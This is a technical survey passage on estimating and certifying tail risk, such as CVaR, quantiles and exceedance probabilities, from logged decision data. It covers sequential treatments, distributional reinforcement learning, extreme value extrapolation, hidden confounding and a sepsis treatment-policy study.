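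Several recent methods return to a known policy when the evidence is insufficient. *SNPL* (2025) uses the data to narrow the set of candidates with a step that depends little on any one record, corrects the remaining bounds for that step, and keeps the baseline if no candidate passes. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers language models that generate N answers and return the best. Its safe-improvement rule increases N only if a lower bound on the improvement over the logging policy, valid for all N, is positive. Both methods concern average outcomes. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) screens candidates with simultaneous bootstrap bounds on their risk and falls back on a safe policy, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many records.

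### Choosing the policy with the best guarantee

Sometimes there is no budget, and the clinic wants the policy with the lowest tail risk. Pessimistic learning chooses the policy with the lowest upper bound on that risk instead of the lowest estimate. In the example with ten experimental treatments, one with no recorded exceedance has an estimate of zero but an upper bound of 0.14, because its weights are 100. The standard treatment's upper bound is about 0.015, so the pessimistic rule keeps it.

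*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* extends the idea from average rewards to CVaR and other risk measures. Let R(π) bound the largest error of the estimated distribution function for policy π, simultaneously for all policies in the class. For losses, the rule picks the policy that minimises

estimated CVaR(π) + L × R(π), where L = D / (1 − α).

Let π̃ be the chosen policy and π* the best one. Then

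CVaR(π̃) ≤ estimated CVaR(π̃) + L × R(π̃)

≤ estimated CVaR(π*) + L × R(π*)

≤ CVaR(π*) + 2L × R(π*).

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because π̃ has the smallest penalised estimate. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the errors of any policy except the best one. The clinic therefore needs good overlap only for that policy, which it doesn't have to identify in advance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how this differs from choosing by point estimates, where the guarantee depends on the worst-estimated option.

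For the clipped CDF estimate, the paper's error bound is

R(π) = (σ + 2) × √(8 [ln(20/δ) + d ln(nm²)] / n) + r.

Here m is the number of actions, and σ is the root mean square, over the logged contexts, of one over the logging policy's probability of taking π's action. d measures how rich the class of policies is, and r is the share of records with contexts where the logging policy never takes π's action. If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least b in every context, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to √(d / (nb)), up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves that no method can achieve a better rate in n, d and b. Learning the policy with the best average outcome has the same rate.

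The constants, however, are large. For the 95% CVaR in the clinic with five treatments, L is again 2,000. With no patient characteristics to use, d is 1, σ is 5 and R is 0.85. The guaranteed gap is 2 × 2,000 × 0.85 = 3,400. A guaranteed gap of 10 would take about 2 billion records.

The penalty would also dominate the choice. If the clinic had given one treatment to 30% of patients and another to 20%, their penalties would differ by about 400, while no CVaR can exceed 100, so the rule would always select the more common treatment, whatever the losses.

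The clinic can keep the argument but replace the penalty by computing an upper bound on each candidate's CVaR from the exceedance band of the last section and choosing the candidate with the lowest bound. The error probability must now be divided among five candidates as well as five thresholds. By the same reasoning, the chosen policy's CVaR is at most its bound. For the treatment with an estimated 95% CVaR of 39.5, the bound rises from 54 to 58. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses the same strategy for average rewards, with a betting-based bound that does not require a maximum weight.

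In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), none of four pessimistic objectives achieved a higher average reward than a simpler method at any penalty strength. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of optimising these objectives over many actions, which a better statistical guarantee does not remove.

Other methods use the tail to choose a policy but don't certify the result. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, estimate the outcome distribution for each patient and treatment, and pick the treatment with the best quantile or CVaR. They can change the criterion without refitting the model. Their guarantee needs overlap for every treatment and depends on the largest estimation error over all patients and treatments. It also applies to each patient's CVaR, which can differ from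 the CVaR of the whole policy. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) optimises a chosen quantile under limits on risk across the whole population.

### What the certificates assume

The finite-sample certificates of Bourigault and Bourigault require known action probabilities and a known bound on the weights. If the clinic has to estimate the probabilities, it can do so on a separate sample and bound how far the estimates might be too high. If the true probabilities might be up to 10% below the estimates, the clinic divides every weight, and W, by 0.9. The chance that they are even lower counts towards δ.

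The clinic must also fix the candidates, the thresholds and the number of records independently of the certification log. A router trained on that log is not a valid candidate, although one trained on an earlier log is. If the clinic tries several kinds of bound and reports whichever succeeds, that is also selection, so it must divide the allowed error probability among those bounds too.

Finally, the certificate covers one decision per request, with future requests drawn from the same population. The theorem's lower limits on the number of records apply even more narrowly, only to candidates that differ enough from one another. A list that repeats five routers 25 times is no harder to search than the five alone, but the simultaneous bound still corrects for 125 candidates.

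## Policies that take many decisions in sequence

So far the clinic has made one decision per patient. Many treatments run over several visits, and the loss that matters is then the total over all visits. At each visit the clinic records the patient's state (what it knows about the patient at that point), the treatment and the loss. The target policy chooses a treatment at every visit.

A sequence of H visits has a single importance weight, the product of the weights of its visits:

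w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H.

A patient's response to a treatment has the same probabilities under both policies, so these cancel in the weight and only the treatment probabilities remain. With this weight, and with the total loss in place of L, the earlier weighted estimates apply unchanged, but they are much noisier.

### What multiplication does to the tail

Suppose the logging policy chooses tablets or injections with equal probability at each of ten visits, and the target policy always gives the injection. Each injection has weight 2 and each tablet weight 0, so a sequence has weight 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if all ten treatments were injections and 0 otherwise. The table shows how quickly the evidence shrinks when 1% of patients under the target policy have a total loss above t.

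| Visits | Weight of a matching sequence | Matches in 10,000 sequences | Matches with a loss above t | Sequences needed for 50 such matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 3 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5 billion |

With ten visits, 91% of logs of 10,000 sequences contain no matching sequence with a loss above t, so the exceedance estimate is 0. If a log contains one, the estimate is 0.10, ten times the true value. Suppose the total losses are exponential with mean 100 and the log has exactly ten matching sequences. The exceedance and self-normalised estimators then both set the 99% quantile and the 99% CVaR equal to the largest of the ten losses, which is 293 on average. The true values are 461 and 561. The empirical-Bernstein upper bound on the exceedance probability is at least 0.88 whatever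 the losses.

When the learned policy is closer to the logging policy, the information in the logged data still shrinks exponentially with the number of visits, only more slowly. If the second moment of the weights is 1.1 at every visit, the second moment of their product is 2.6 after 10 visits, 117 after 50 and about 190 million after 200.

Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that this limits CVaR estimates too. For a long enough log, the worst-case expected error of any estimator is at least a constant times D/(1 − α) × √(E₀[w²]/n), where w is the weight of the whole sequence. The proof uses a problem with a single decision, so applying it to sequences means treating each possible course of treatment as a separate action, with data on one course giving no information about another. An estimator can do better only by assuming that data on some courses are informative about others.

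### Why step-by-step weighting does not carry over

A simple way to improve the estimate of the mean total loss is to estimate each visit's mean loss separately and add the results. The loss at the third visit can depend only on the first three treatments, so it needs only the weight w₁ × w₂ × w₃. In the ten-visit example, the estimate for the first visit then uses about 5,000 sequences, the second about 2,500, and the last only ten.

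Huang and colleagues note that this method has no clear counterpart for a distribution function. The indicator that a total is at most t is not a sum of one term per visit. For example, if three visits each cost 40, the clinic cannot tell until the third that the total exceeds a budget of 100.

When losses cannot be negative, a sequence's total loss is certain to exceed t once its running total does, because later treatments can't reduce it. The exceedance estimate can therefore weight such a sequence by the product of its weights only up to the visit at which it passed t. The estimate remains unbiased because the remaining weights have an expected product of one, given the history up to that visit.

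Suppose each injection has a 1 in 1000 chance of a disaster that exceeds the budget by itself, and that there are no other losses. About 1% of patients then exceed the budget over ten visits. With 10,000 sequences, dropping the later weights reduces the standard error of the exceedance estimate from 0.032 to 0.014, which is still larger than the 0.01 being estimated. Dropping them does not improve the CDF estimate, because a patient who has stayed within the budget may still exceed it at the last visit.

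### A recursion for the total loss

Let F_h(t | x) be the probability, under the target policy, that the losses from visit h onwards total at most t for a patient in state x. Those losses total at most t exactly when the losses after visit h total at most t − L_h. Averaging over the treatment, the loss and the next state X′ gives

F_h(t | x) = E[F_{h+1}(t − L_h | X′) | x] = E₀[w_h × F_{h+1}(t − L_h | X′) | x].

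After the last visit there are no more losses, so F_{H+1}(t) is 1 if t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. If later losses are discounted by a factor γ per visit, t − L_h becomes (t − L_h)/γ. Sobel derived the recursion in 1982 for rewards that the state and action fully determine, and Huang and colleagues extended it to random rewards.

Suppose each of two visits independently produces a loss of 100 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise, and let Fₜ(x) be the probability that the total loss from visit t onward is at most x. Then F₂(100) = 1 and F₂(0) = 0.9, so F₁(100) = 0.9 × F₂(100) + 0.1 × F₂(0) = 0.99.

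The recursion assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). If this holds, an analyst can fit a model of each visit and chain the models together, even if no logged patient followed the target policy throughout. In the ten-visit example, about 5,000 patients had an injection at each visit, so the log has about 50,000 injection records and 50 disasters. If earlier treatments have no lasting effect, the estimate of the 1% exceedance probability has a standard error of 0.0014, one tenth that of the best weighted estimate.

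If the Markov property fails, the error can be large and go unnoticed. Suppose a disaster strikes 1% of the patients who had injections at all ten visits, and nobody else. Only 1 in 512 of the patients injected at the tenth visit also had the nine earlier injections. A model whose state omits the treatment history would therefore estimate the risk of injecting at every visit as 0.002%, when it is 1%.

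### The doubly robust estimate for sequences

Applying the weighted recursion directly to each logged sequence only reproduces the product of the weights. Huang and colleagues add a model at each step, as in the one-step doubly robust estimate. Let M_h(t | x, a) be the model's prediction of the distribution function from visit h onwards, and M_h(t | x, π) its average over the target policy's treatments. For each logged sequence, the calculation starts at the last visit and works backwards:

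F̂_h(t) = M_h(t | x_h, π) + w_h × [F̂_{h+1}(t − L_h) − M_h(t | x_h, a_h)].

The estimate is the average of F̂₁(t) over the sequences. When each sequence has only one visit, it reduces to the earlier formula. It is unbiased under the same conditions, even if the Markov property fails, and it needs the same repair wherever it decreases as t increases.

With a perfect model, n times its variance is

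Var[F₁(t | X₁)] + Σ_h E₀[(w₁ × … × w_h)² × Var(F_{h+1}(t − Z_h | X_{h+1}) | the past up to treatment h)],

where Z_h is the total loss up to and including visit h. A perfect model removes the noise from the logging policy's choices, but the noise from losses and changes of state remains, multiplied by the squared weights. In the disaster example, the standard error is again 0.014, about the same as from dropping the later weights.

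Huang and colleagues prove that this variance is the Cramér–Rao lower bound, the smallest that any unbiased estimator can have, for problems with finitely many states in which each state can occur at only one step. Their proof also assumes that the state and the running total identify the whole history. This assumption rules out pooling patients who reached the same state by different routes, which is how the fitted model achieved 0.0014. Estimators of the mean that weight states instead of whole histories use such pooling, and Huang and colleagues leave extending them to distribution functions as future work.

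The proven error bound for the repaired estimate grows as W^H, where W is the largest weight of a single decision. W^H is about 270 in the ten-visit example, so the bound is as uninformative there as the one-step bound. Implementations should start from the recursion, because the paper's written-out sum subtracts the loss from one visit too many from each model threshold.

### Tests on a cliff and a diabetes simulator

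Huang and colleagues tested the estimate on the two 200-step tasks described earlier. The cliff task is a 4 × 12 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, stepping off the cliff gives −100, and in every cell there is a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff. In the diabetes task, a controller chooses among six insulin doses and receives a reward of 1 when blood glucose is in range, −1 when it is too high and −2 when it is too low. The logging policies mixed the target policy with random choices in varying proportions. For the cliff task, the researchers cross-fitted the model on two halves of each log and deliberately set its horizon to 201 steps instead of 200.

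The experiments, repeated 1,000 times on the cliff and 100 times on the simulator, measured the error in the distribution function, the mean and the average of the worst 25% of outcomes. In both tasks, the doubly robust estimates, with and without self-normalised weights, had lower errors than all the purely weighted ones. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes better than the doubly robust estimates. On the cliff, the model predicted low costs well and high costs poorly, and the correction made up for the poor predictions. The paper shows the errors only in charts. The worst 25% is also a much larger tail than the worst 1%, which might be what a safety limit covers.

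### Weighting whole sequences in practice

Chandak and colleagues used the weighted CDF estimate without a model, so their method does not need the Markov property. They tested it on three simulated tasks:

- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, the policy sets two parameters of a formula that turns blood glucose and meal size into an insulin dose. Each sequence is one day.
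- In a recommender system, the reward is the user's interest in the recommended item.
- In a gridworld with eight possible moves, the policy sees only part of the state, and the log comes from two logging policies.

The target policies were near-optimal. The logging policies followed the target half the time and chose at random otherwise, except that one of the two gridworld logging policies followed it 75% of the time. The weight on any single decision therefore could not exceed 2, which is fairly favourable for weighting.

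Over 30 trials per task, Chandak and colleagues computed bounds with a 5% failure rate for the whole distribution function, the mean, the variance, the median and CVaR. They used 5% of each log to place the thresholds of the confidence band and the rest to compute the band. The band's bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only for the mean. For the variance, the band needed as little as a tenth of the data that a specialised method needed. That method's formula squares a weighted average and so squares the weights again.

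Bounds on the variance, like those on CVaR, tightened more slowly than bounds on the median, but the paper shows this only in charts and gives no ratio. For a single decision with exponential losses and a log of actions chosen by a fair coin, the large-sample formulas suggest that estimating the 95% CVaR takes about 26 times as many records as estimating the median with the same error in dollars.

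In another test, the users' interest in five items changed over 1,000 logged episodes, and the target policy was near-optimal for the next episode. The ordinary band failed to contain the next episode's distribution when interests changed quickly. Another version fitted a trend to the estimates at each threshold and extrapolated it, which gave more accurate but wider bounds.

### Learning the distribution from logged transitions

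The third approach learns the distribution of future losses directly and uses no products of weights. It is called offline distributional reinforcement learning. Its data are transitions, each a state, an action, a loss and the next state. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, introduced earlier for its network that returns any requested quantile, applies the recursion in rounds:

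1. For each transition, draw a next action from the target policy.
2. Draw a future loss for the next state and that action from the network's current distribution, by asking for a quantile at a random level.
3. Discount it and add the logged loss, which gives one simulated total.
4. Refit the network to these totals and repeat.

Under the paper's assumptions, the error of the learned distribution shrinks as N^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of transitions, d the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the target. This matches the rate that standard methods achieve for the mean alone. Still, with ten inputs and β = 2, halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. The bound is also proportional to (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is 1,000 when γ is 0.99.

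The theorem measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average over all levels of the gap between the true and estimated quantiles. CVaR(α) is the average of the quantiles above α, so its error is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by 1 − α. At the 99% level, a distance of $1 therefore allows a CVaR error of up to $100. The distance doesn't limit the error of any single quantile.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The log must cover the situations that the target policy would reach. Applying the recursion to any distribution the network can represent must give a sufficiently smooth quantile function. The density of the simulated totals must stay away from zero near their quantiles, which rules out a loss that is 1000 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the error fell with more data and rose with a larger share of random actions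 in the log. A second test used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, but it compared only average outcomes.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, studied how to measure the mismatch when refitting. A logged transition shows only one of the possible next states, so the best fit under the chosen measure has to be the mixture over all of them. Some natural distances between distributions don't have this property. With finitely many states, several suitable measures give a Wasserstein error that shrinks at nearly 1/√N, but the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state and action in the log. Hong and colleagues also assume that the model family contains the result of applying the recursion to any of its members, which they acknowledge may be too restrictive in practice. On seven Atari games with up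 to 10,000 transitions, their methods had lower errors than existing methods in most games. The target and logging policies in these tests were similar, acting at random 30% and 40% of the time respectively.

*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to several outcomes at once. The extended method still requires the Markov property, overlap and no unrecorded causes of the logged decisions.

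The tail is the least certain part of a learned distribution. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error of a learned quantile after one update, like that of a weighted quantile, is inversely proportional to the density at that quantile. For exponential losses, their large-sample limit on the standard error is ten times higher at the 99% quantile than at the median. They therefore train ten networks and shift each quantile in the pessimistic direction, in proportion to how much the networks' estimates of it differ. In an inventory simulation with ten random seeds, a policy trained this way had a better mean and CVaR than one trained with the same pessimism at every quantile. However, all ten networks learn from the same log, so they may all assign zero probability to a disaster missing from it.

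## Losses the log cannot show

A log can lack a large loss because the logging policy never took the action that leads to it, or because the loss is rare and none of the patients who received the action suffered it. A better estimator does not help in either case. The clinic can only work out how bad the missing losses might be, add an assumption that narrows the range, or collect new records.

### Contexts that the logging policy never covered

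Suppose the logging policy never gave injections to patients over 80, but the target policy would. The clinic can compute the share u of such patients from the logged contexts and the two policies, without looking at any losses.

The log sets no limit on these patients' losses, which could all equal D. In that worst case they add u to the exceedance probability at every threshold below D:

G_max(t) = G_c(t) + u,

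where G_c(t) is the probability that a patient is in a covered context and has a loss above t. The exceedance estimate from the covered records estimates G_c(t) without bias. The highest possible CVaR is then the area under G_max(t) / (1 − α), capped at one. Once u reaches 1 − α, that ratio is at least one at every threshold, so the bound on CVaR equals D whatever the covered patients' losses.

The table shows this for D = 100. Covered patients follow the fee schedule of the earlier example exactly, so there is no sampling error.

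| Uncovered share of patients | Highest possible mean | Highest possible 95% quantile | Highest possible 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 30 | 39.5 |
| 1% | 14 | 30 | 53 |
| 3% | 16 | 30 | 81 |
| 5% | 17 | 75 | 100 |

If 5% of patients are uncovered, the mean is still known to within 5, but the bound on the 95% CVaR is uninformative. The bound on the 99% CVaR becomes uninformative when only 1% are uncovered. More records from the same logging policy would not change this.

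Whether the worst case is a high or a low value depends on whether the data are losses or rewards. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* uses rewards, so it sets the cautious distribution function for an uncovered record to 1 at every threshold. For losses, the function is 0 at every threshold below D. Copying the published 1 into a program for losses would give the uncovered patients a loss of zero, and the 95% CVaR in the last row of the table would be 39 instead of 100.

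Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) estimates the covered part by weighting and bounds the uncovered part by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly with the context. The paper deals with average outcomes, but its argument also works at each threshold because an exceedance probability is the average of an indicator. Suppose that 2% of 80-year-olds exceed the budget after an injection, and the clinic assumes that this rate rises by at most half a percentage point per year of age. Then at most 4% of 84-year-olds exceed it. If all the uncovered patients are 84 and make up 5% of the total, they add at most 0.2 percentage points to the exceedance probability, compared with up to 5 without the assumption. The clinic may find evidence against the assumption at ages with injection records, but it has no records to test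 it above 80.

### No exceedance among the matching records

Now suppose that the log does contain m records that match the target policy, all with equal weight, and that none has a loss above a threshold t chosen in advance. If the true exceedance probability is p, the chance of such a log is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ ln(20) / m ≈ 3 / m.

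Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* discusses other confidence levels, for which the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), or 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Drug-safety staff also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

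The clinic with five treatments had 2,000 matching patients and none had a loss above 75, so the bound on G(75) is 0.0015. The clinic would need 299 matching records with no loss above the threshold to certify a 99% quantile this way, and about 3,000 to certify a 99.9% quantile.

When weights differ between records, the bound becomes 3W/n. This is because G(t) = E₀[w × 1{L > t}] is at most W times the probability that a logged record has a positive weight and a loss above t, and the rule of three bounds that probability by 3/n. Using the effective sample size in place of n/W can make the bound too small. In the log of 10,000 patients with injection weights of 3.75, the effective sample size is about 3,460, which would give a bound of 0.0009, but the correct bound is 0.0011 if all the large losses follow injections.

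A bound on the exceedance probability limits CVaR only in combination with a maximum loss. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with q = t gives

CVaR(α) ≤ t + (D − t) × G(t) / (1 − α).

With G(75) ≤ 0.0015 and D = 100, the 99% CVaR is at most 79. If one patient's loss could reach 10,000, the upper bound from the same log would be about 1,560.

These estimates assume that the clinic would have recorded any severe harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* discusses how thoroughly, and for how long, a study's investigators looked for harm. A log that ends six months after treatment contains no losses from the second year, however many patients it includes.

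### Extrapolating past the largest recorded loss

Extreme value theory uses the moderately large losses, which the log does contain, to estimate the very large ones. For a tail that falls like a power law,

Q(1 − p) ≈ Q(1 − s) × (s / p)^γ,

where s is a tail share with enough data, p is a much smaller one, and the tail index γ is one over the exponent of the power law. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, estimate γ from weighted records:

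estimated γ = (1 / (ns)) × Σᵢ wᵢ × ln(Lᵢ / Q̂(1 − s)) × 1{Lᵢ > Q̂(1 − s)}.

This is the weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of how far the large losses lie beyond the quantile Q̂(1 − s).

If a fair-coin log of 10,000 records has a 98% quantile of 200, with 100 matching records beyond it and an estimated γ of 1/3, the 99.99% quantile is about 200 × 200^(1/3) = 1,170. Fewer than one matching record would be expected to exceed that level. The CVaR there is the quantile divided by 1 − γ, or about 1,750. The estimate of γ has a standard error of 0.033, and changing γ by one standard error moves the quantile to 980 or 1,400.

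Deuber and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 from a distribution with γ = 1/3. Ordinary quantile estimates were strongly biased once the expected number of observations beyond the quantile fell below one, while extrapolation from the 90% level was nearly unbiased. In simulations with confounded treatment and up to 5,000 records, their estimator had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its intervals covered the true value close to the intended 90% of the time. Every simulated outcome had the power-law tail that the method assumes.

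A small s leaves few records and a noisy estimate of γ, while a large s includes losses that don't yet follow the tail's shape. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a related method, peaks over threshold, which fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above a threshold and computes CVaR at higher levels from the fit. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off, and the paper sets it automatically because the loss distribution keeps changing while a policy learns.

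Adding a fixed amount to every loss also changes the estimate of γ. If the clinic added a consultation fee of 200 to every bill in the example, the estimated γ would fall from 0.33 to about 0.19, and the extrapolated quantile would be about 910 instead of 1,170 after subtracting the fee again. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) proposes an estimator designed to be unaffected by such shifts. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) extrapolates separately for patients with different characteristics. The method has to start from less extreme quantiles because its regression becomes unreliable far into the tail.

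Extrapolation still requires overlap and no hidden confounders, and it also assumes that the same mechanism produces moderate and extreme losses. Ordinary bills contain no information about an allergic reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000 and costs 50 times the largest bill. A power law has no maximum, so an extrapolated quantile can exceed D.

Two studies use extreme value theory to forecast harm from language models at deployment. They sample answers from the model itself instead of reweighting a log. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each query. If this probability is above some limit for a share r of queries, the chance that n new queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000, that is 63%. To test its forecasts, the paper split 7,725 queries into an evaluation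 set (30%) and a simulated deployment (70%). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) aims to forecast harm over billions of queries, but it leaves tests of the fit and uncertainty estimates to future work.

### What truncating the weights does to the tail

Many analysts cap large weights at some value c to reduce the noise. Taufiq describes this as trading variance for bias. For the exceedance estimate the bias is

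−E₀[(w − c)₊ × 1{L > t}],

which is never positive, so capping makes the tail look lighter. It does the most damage when the large losses follow actions that the logging policy avoided, because those records have the largest weights.

Suppose the logging policy gave injections to 1% of patients and the target policy would give them to 75%, so each injection record has weight 75. The loss exceeds the budget after 4% of injections and 1% of tablets. The true exceedance probability under the target policy is therefore 3.25%. The table shows the average estimates when weights are capped at 10.

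| Estimate | Without a cap | Weights capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance estimate | 3.25% | 0.65% |
| Self-normalised, large log | 3.25% | 1.9% |
| One minus the CDF estimate | 3.25% | 66% |

With 10,000 records, the cap cuts the standard error of the exceedance estimate from 1.5 to 0.2 percentage points. The capped estimate therefore looks precise, although it is a fifth of the true value. Self-normalising after capping estimates the risk of a different policy, which gives injections to 29% of patients. Here that policy is safer than the target policy, so the estimate is too low, but if injections were the safer treatment, it would be too high. The CDF estimate counts all the removed weight as losses above the budget. This worst case shows how little can be concluded from the capped log. Raising very small logging probabilities to a minimum value has the same effect as a cap.

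### Estimated probabilities and hidden reasons

If doctors chose the treatments, the clinic has to estimate the logging probabilities, and the doctors may have acted on something that nobody recorded. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, limit both problems with one number, Γ. They assume that the true odds of the logged action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of Γ. If p̂ is the estimated probability of the action and π the target policy's, the true weight then lies between

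π × [1 + (1/p̂ − 1) / Γ] and π × [1 + Γ × (1/p̂ − 1)].

For p̂ = 0.2 and a target policy that always takes the action, the estimated weight is 5, and Γ = 2 allows anything from 3 to 9. The cautious calculation gives records within the budget their lowest weight and records above it their highest. With 1,960 patients within a budget of 30 and 40 above it, the exceedance probability rises from 2% to

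(40 × 9) / (1,960 × 3 + 40 × 9) = 5.8%.

With Γ = 3 it is 10%. So if the odds can be off by a factor of two, we cannot certify that the 95% quantile is at most 30, even before allowing for sampling error.

Ek and colleagues use this to set a limit on the next patient's loss. They bound that patient's weight using part of the log, and treat the patient as one more record with the largest possible loss. The probability that the loss stays within the limit is at least the chosen level, averaged over logs as well as patients. A certificate is a stronger guarantee, because it must hold for the quantile itself in at least 95% of logs. In a simulation with known logging probabilities, the ordinary weighted quantile was too low in the tail, but their limit remained valid.

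They also applied the method to blood mercury in 1,107 Americans, comparing people who ate more than 12 servings of seafood a month with people who ate at most one. The estimated mean for women under high consumption was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method's lower bound on the share of women who would stay below 8 under high consumption was only about 80% if the model of who eats seafood was exactly right, and about 50% with Γ = 3. Under low consumption the bound was about 95% in both cases. Because these are lower bounds, they do not show that 20% or 50% of women would exceed the guideline.

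Errors in the weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If each weight is 10% too high, the product after 20 decisions is 6.7 times its correct value. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, found that even a little hidden confounding at every decision can heavily bias the estimates. They obtained useful worst-case bounds on average outcomes by assuming that the confounding affects only one decision, and tested the bounds on simulated sepsis care and simulated support for autistic children.

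### A changed population

To allow for a difference between next year's patients and those in the log, Chandak and colleagues assume that the target policy's distribution functions in the two populations differ by at most ε at any threshold, and widen the confidence band by ε on each side. For losses the upper edge of the exceedance band becomes

min{1, G₊(t) + ε} for every t below D.

The table applies this to the clinic's five-threshold band.

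| Allowed shift ε | Upper bound on the 95% quantile | Upper bound on the 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 68 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |

A shift affects the bound in the same way as uncovered contexts. If a new group makes up a share u of next year's patients and the rest are unchanged, ε is at most u. The clinic can't determine ε from the log, so it has to choose it from other knowledge, such as how much the patient mix changed in past years.

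### A sepsis study from November 2026

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, encountered most of these problems at once. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and every four hours doctors decide how much fluid and how much blood-pressure medication (vasopressor) to give. In the proposed policy, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight of 25 dose combinations, with repeats allowed, and a separate model picks one by its estimated long-term value. The log contains records of American intensive-care patients, and the researchers set aside 500 patients for testing.

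The log did not record how likely the doctors were to choose each dose, so Pei and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the logged doses. They raised every predicted probability to at least 0.0001, rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, and kept each decision's weight between 1/20 and 20. They then multiplied the weights along each patient's stay, self-normalised the products and used them to correct an outcome model.

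Limiting the single-decision weights to between 1/20 and 20 changed 47% of them. Weights average one under the logging policy, so at most about 5% of them can exceed 20 if the fitted probabilities are right. Most of the changed weights must therefore have been below 1/20, at decisions where the doctors chose a dose that the new policy would hardly ever choose. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight.

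The score was +1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by 1% per decision. The estimated average was 0.88 for the new policy and 0.67 for the fitted model of the doctors, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.09 to 0.30. Removing the limits on the weights left the new policy's estimate at 0.88. But the interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients with the fitted models held fixed, so it omits the uncertainty in fitting those models. The same estimator gave −1.50 for a policy that chooses doses at random and 1.02 for a variant of the new policy, although true values must lie between −1 and 1. With so little weighted evidence, the result depends mainly on the outcome model. The outcome model alone also gives the new policy a higher average, 0.69 against 0.57, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates use that model.

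Pei and colleagues caution that the values are not changes in mortality. They are even less informative about rare harm. The score records only survival, so an injury from excess fluid or vasopressors does not affect it if the patient lives. The 95% CVaR would not help either, because about 15% of the patients died, and the worst 5% of outcomes would all be deaths under any policy with a mortality above 5%. Even if all 500 patients had followed the new policy, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to 0.6% of patients.

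To handle overlap for 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the researchers instead mixed the new policy with the fitted model of the doctors' decisions until no weight could exceed 20. This changes the policy being evaluated rather than adjusting the weights directly, so a clinic can deploy exactly the policy it evaluated. The estimated gain was 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17.

### What new samples buy

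When an evaluator can generate new data, Tail-Influence Sampling, published by Bourigault and colleagues in September 2026, directs the effort to where the uncertainty about CVaR arises. It applies to simulators and language-model workflows that can restart from any chosen state. The method has four steps:

1. Sample every combination of state and action equally often in a short pilot, and fit a model of what follows each.
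2. Use the model to calculate how much each pilot sample would change the CVaR estimate, adding up its effects wherever the same combination recurs in a run.
3. Compute the standard deviation σ of these effects for each combination, and allocate the remaining samples in proportion to σ, with a small share spread evenly.
4. Estimate CVaR from the new samples only.

The squared error of the final estimate is approximately the sum of σ²/n over the combinations, where n is the number of samples each receives. If two combinations have σ of 1 and 3, splitting N samples equally gives a squared error of 20/N, while giving one quarter to the first and three quarters to the second gives 16/N. If only one of ten equally visited combinations affects the tail, giving it all the samples cuts the squared error to a tenth.

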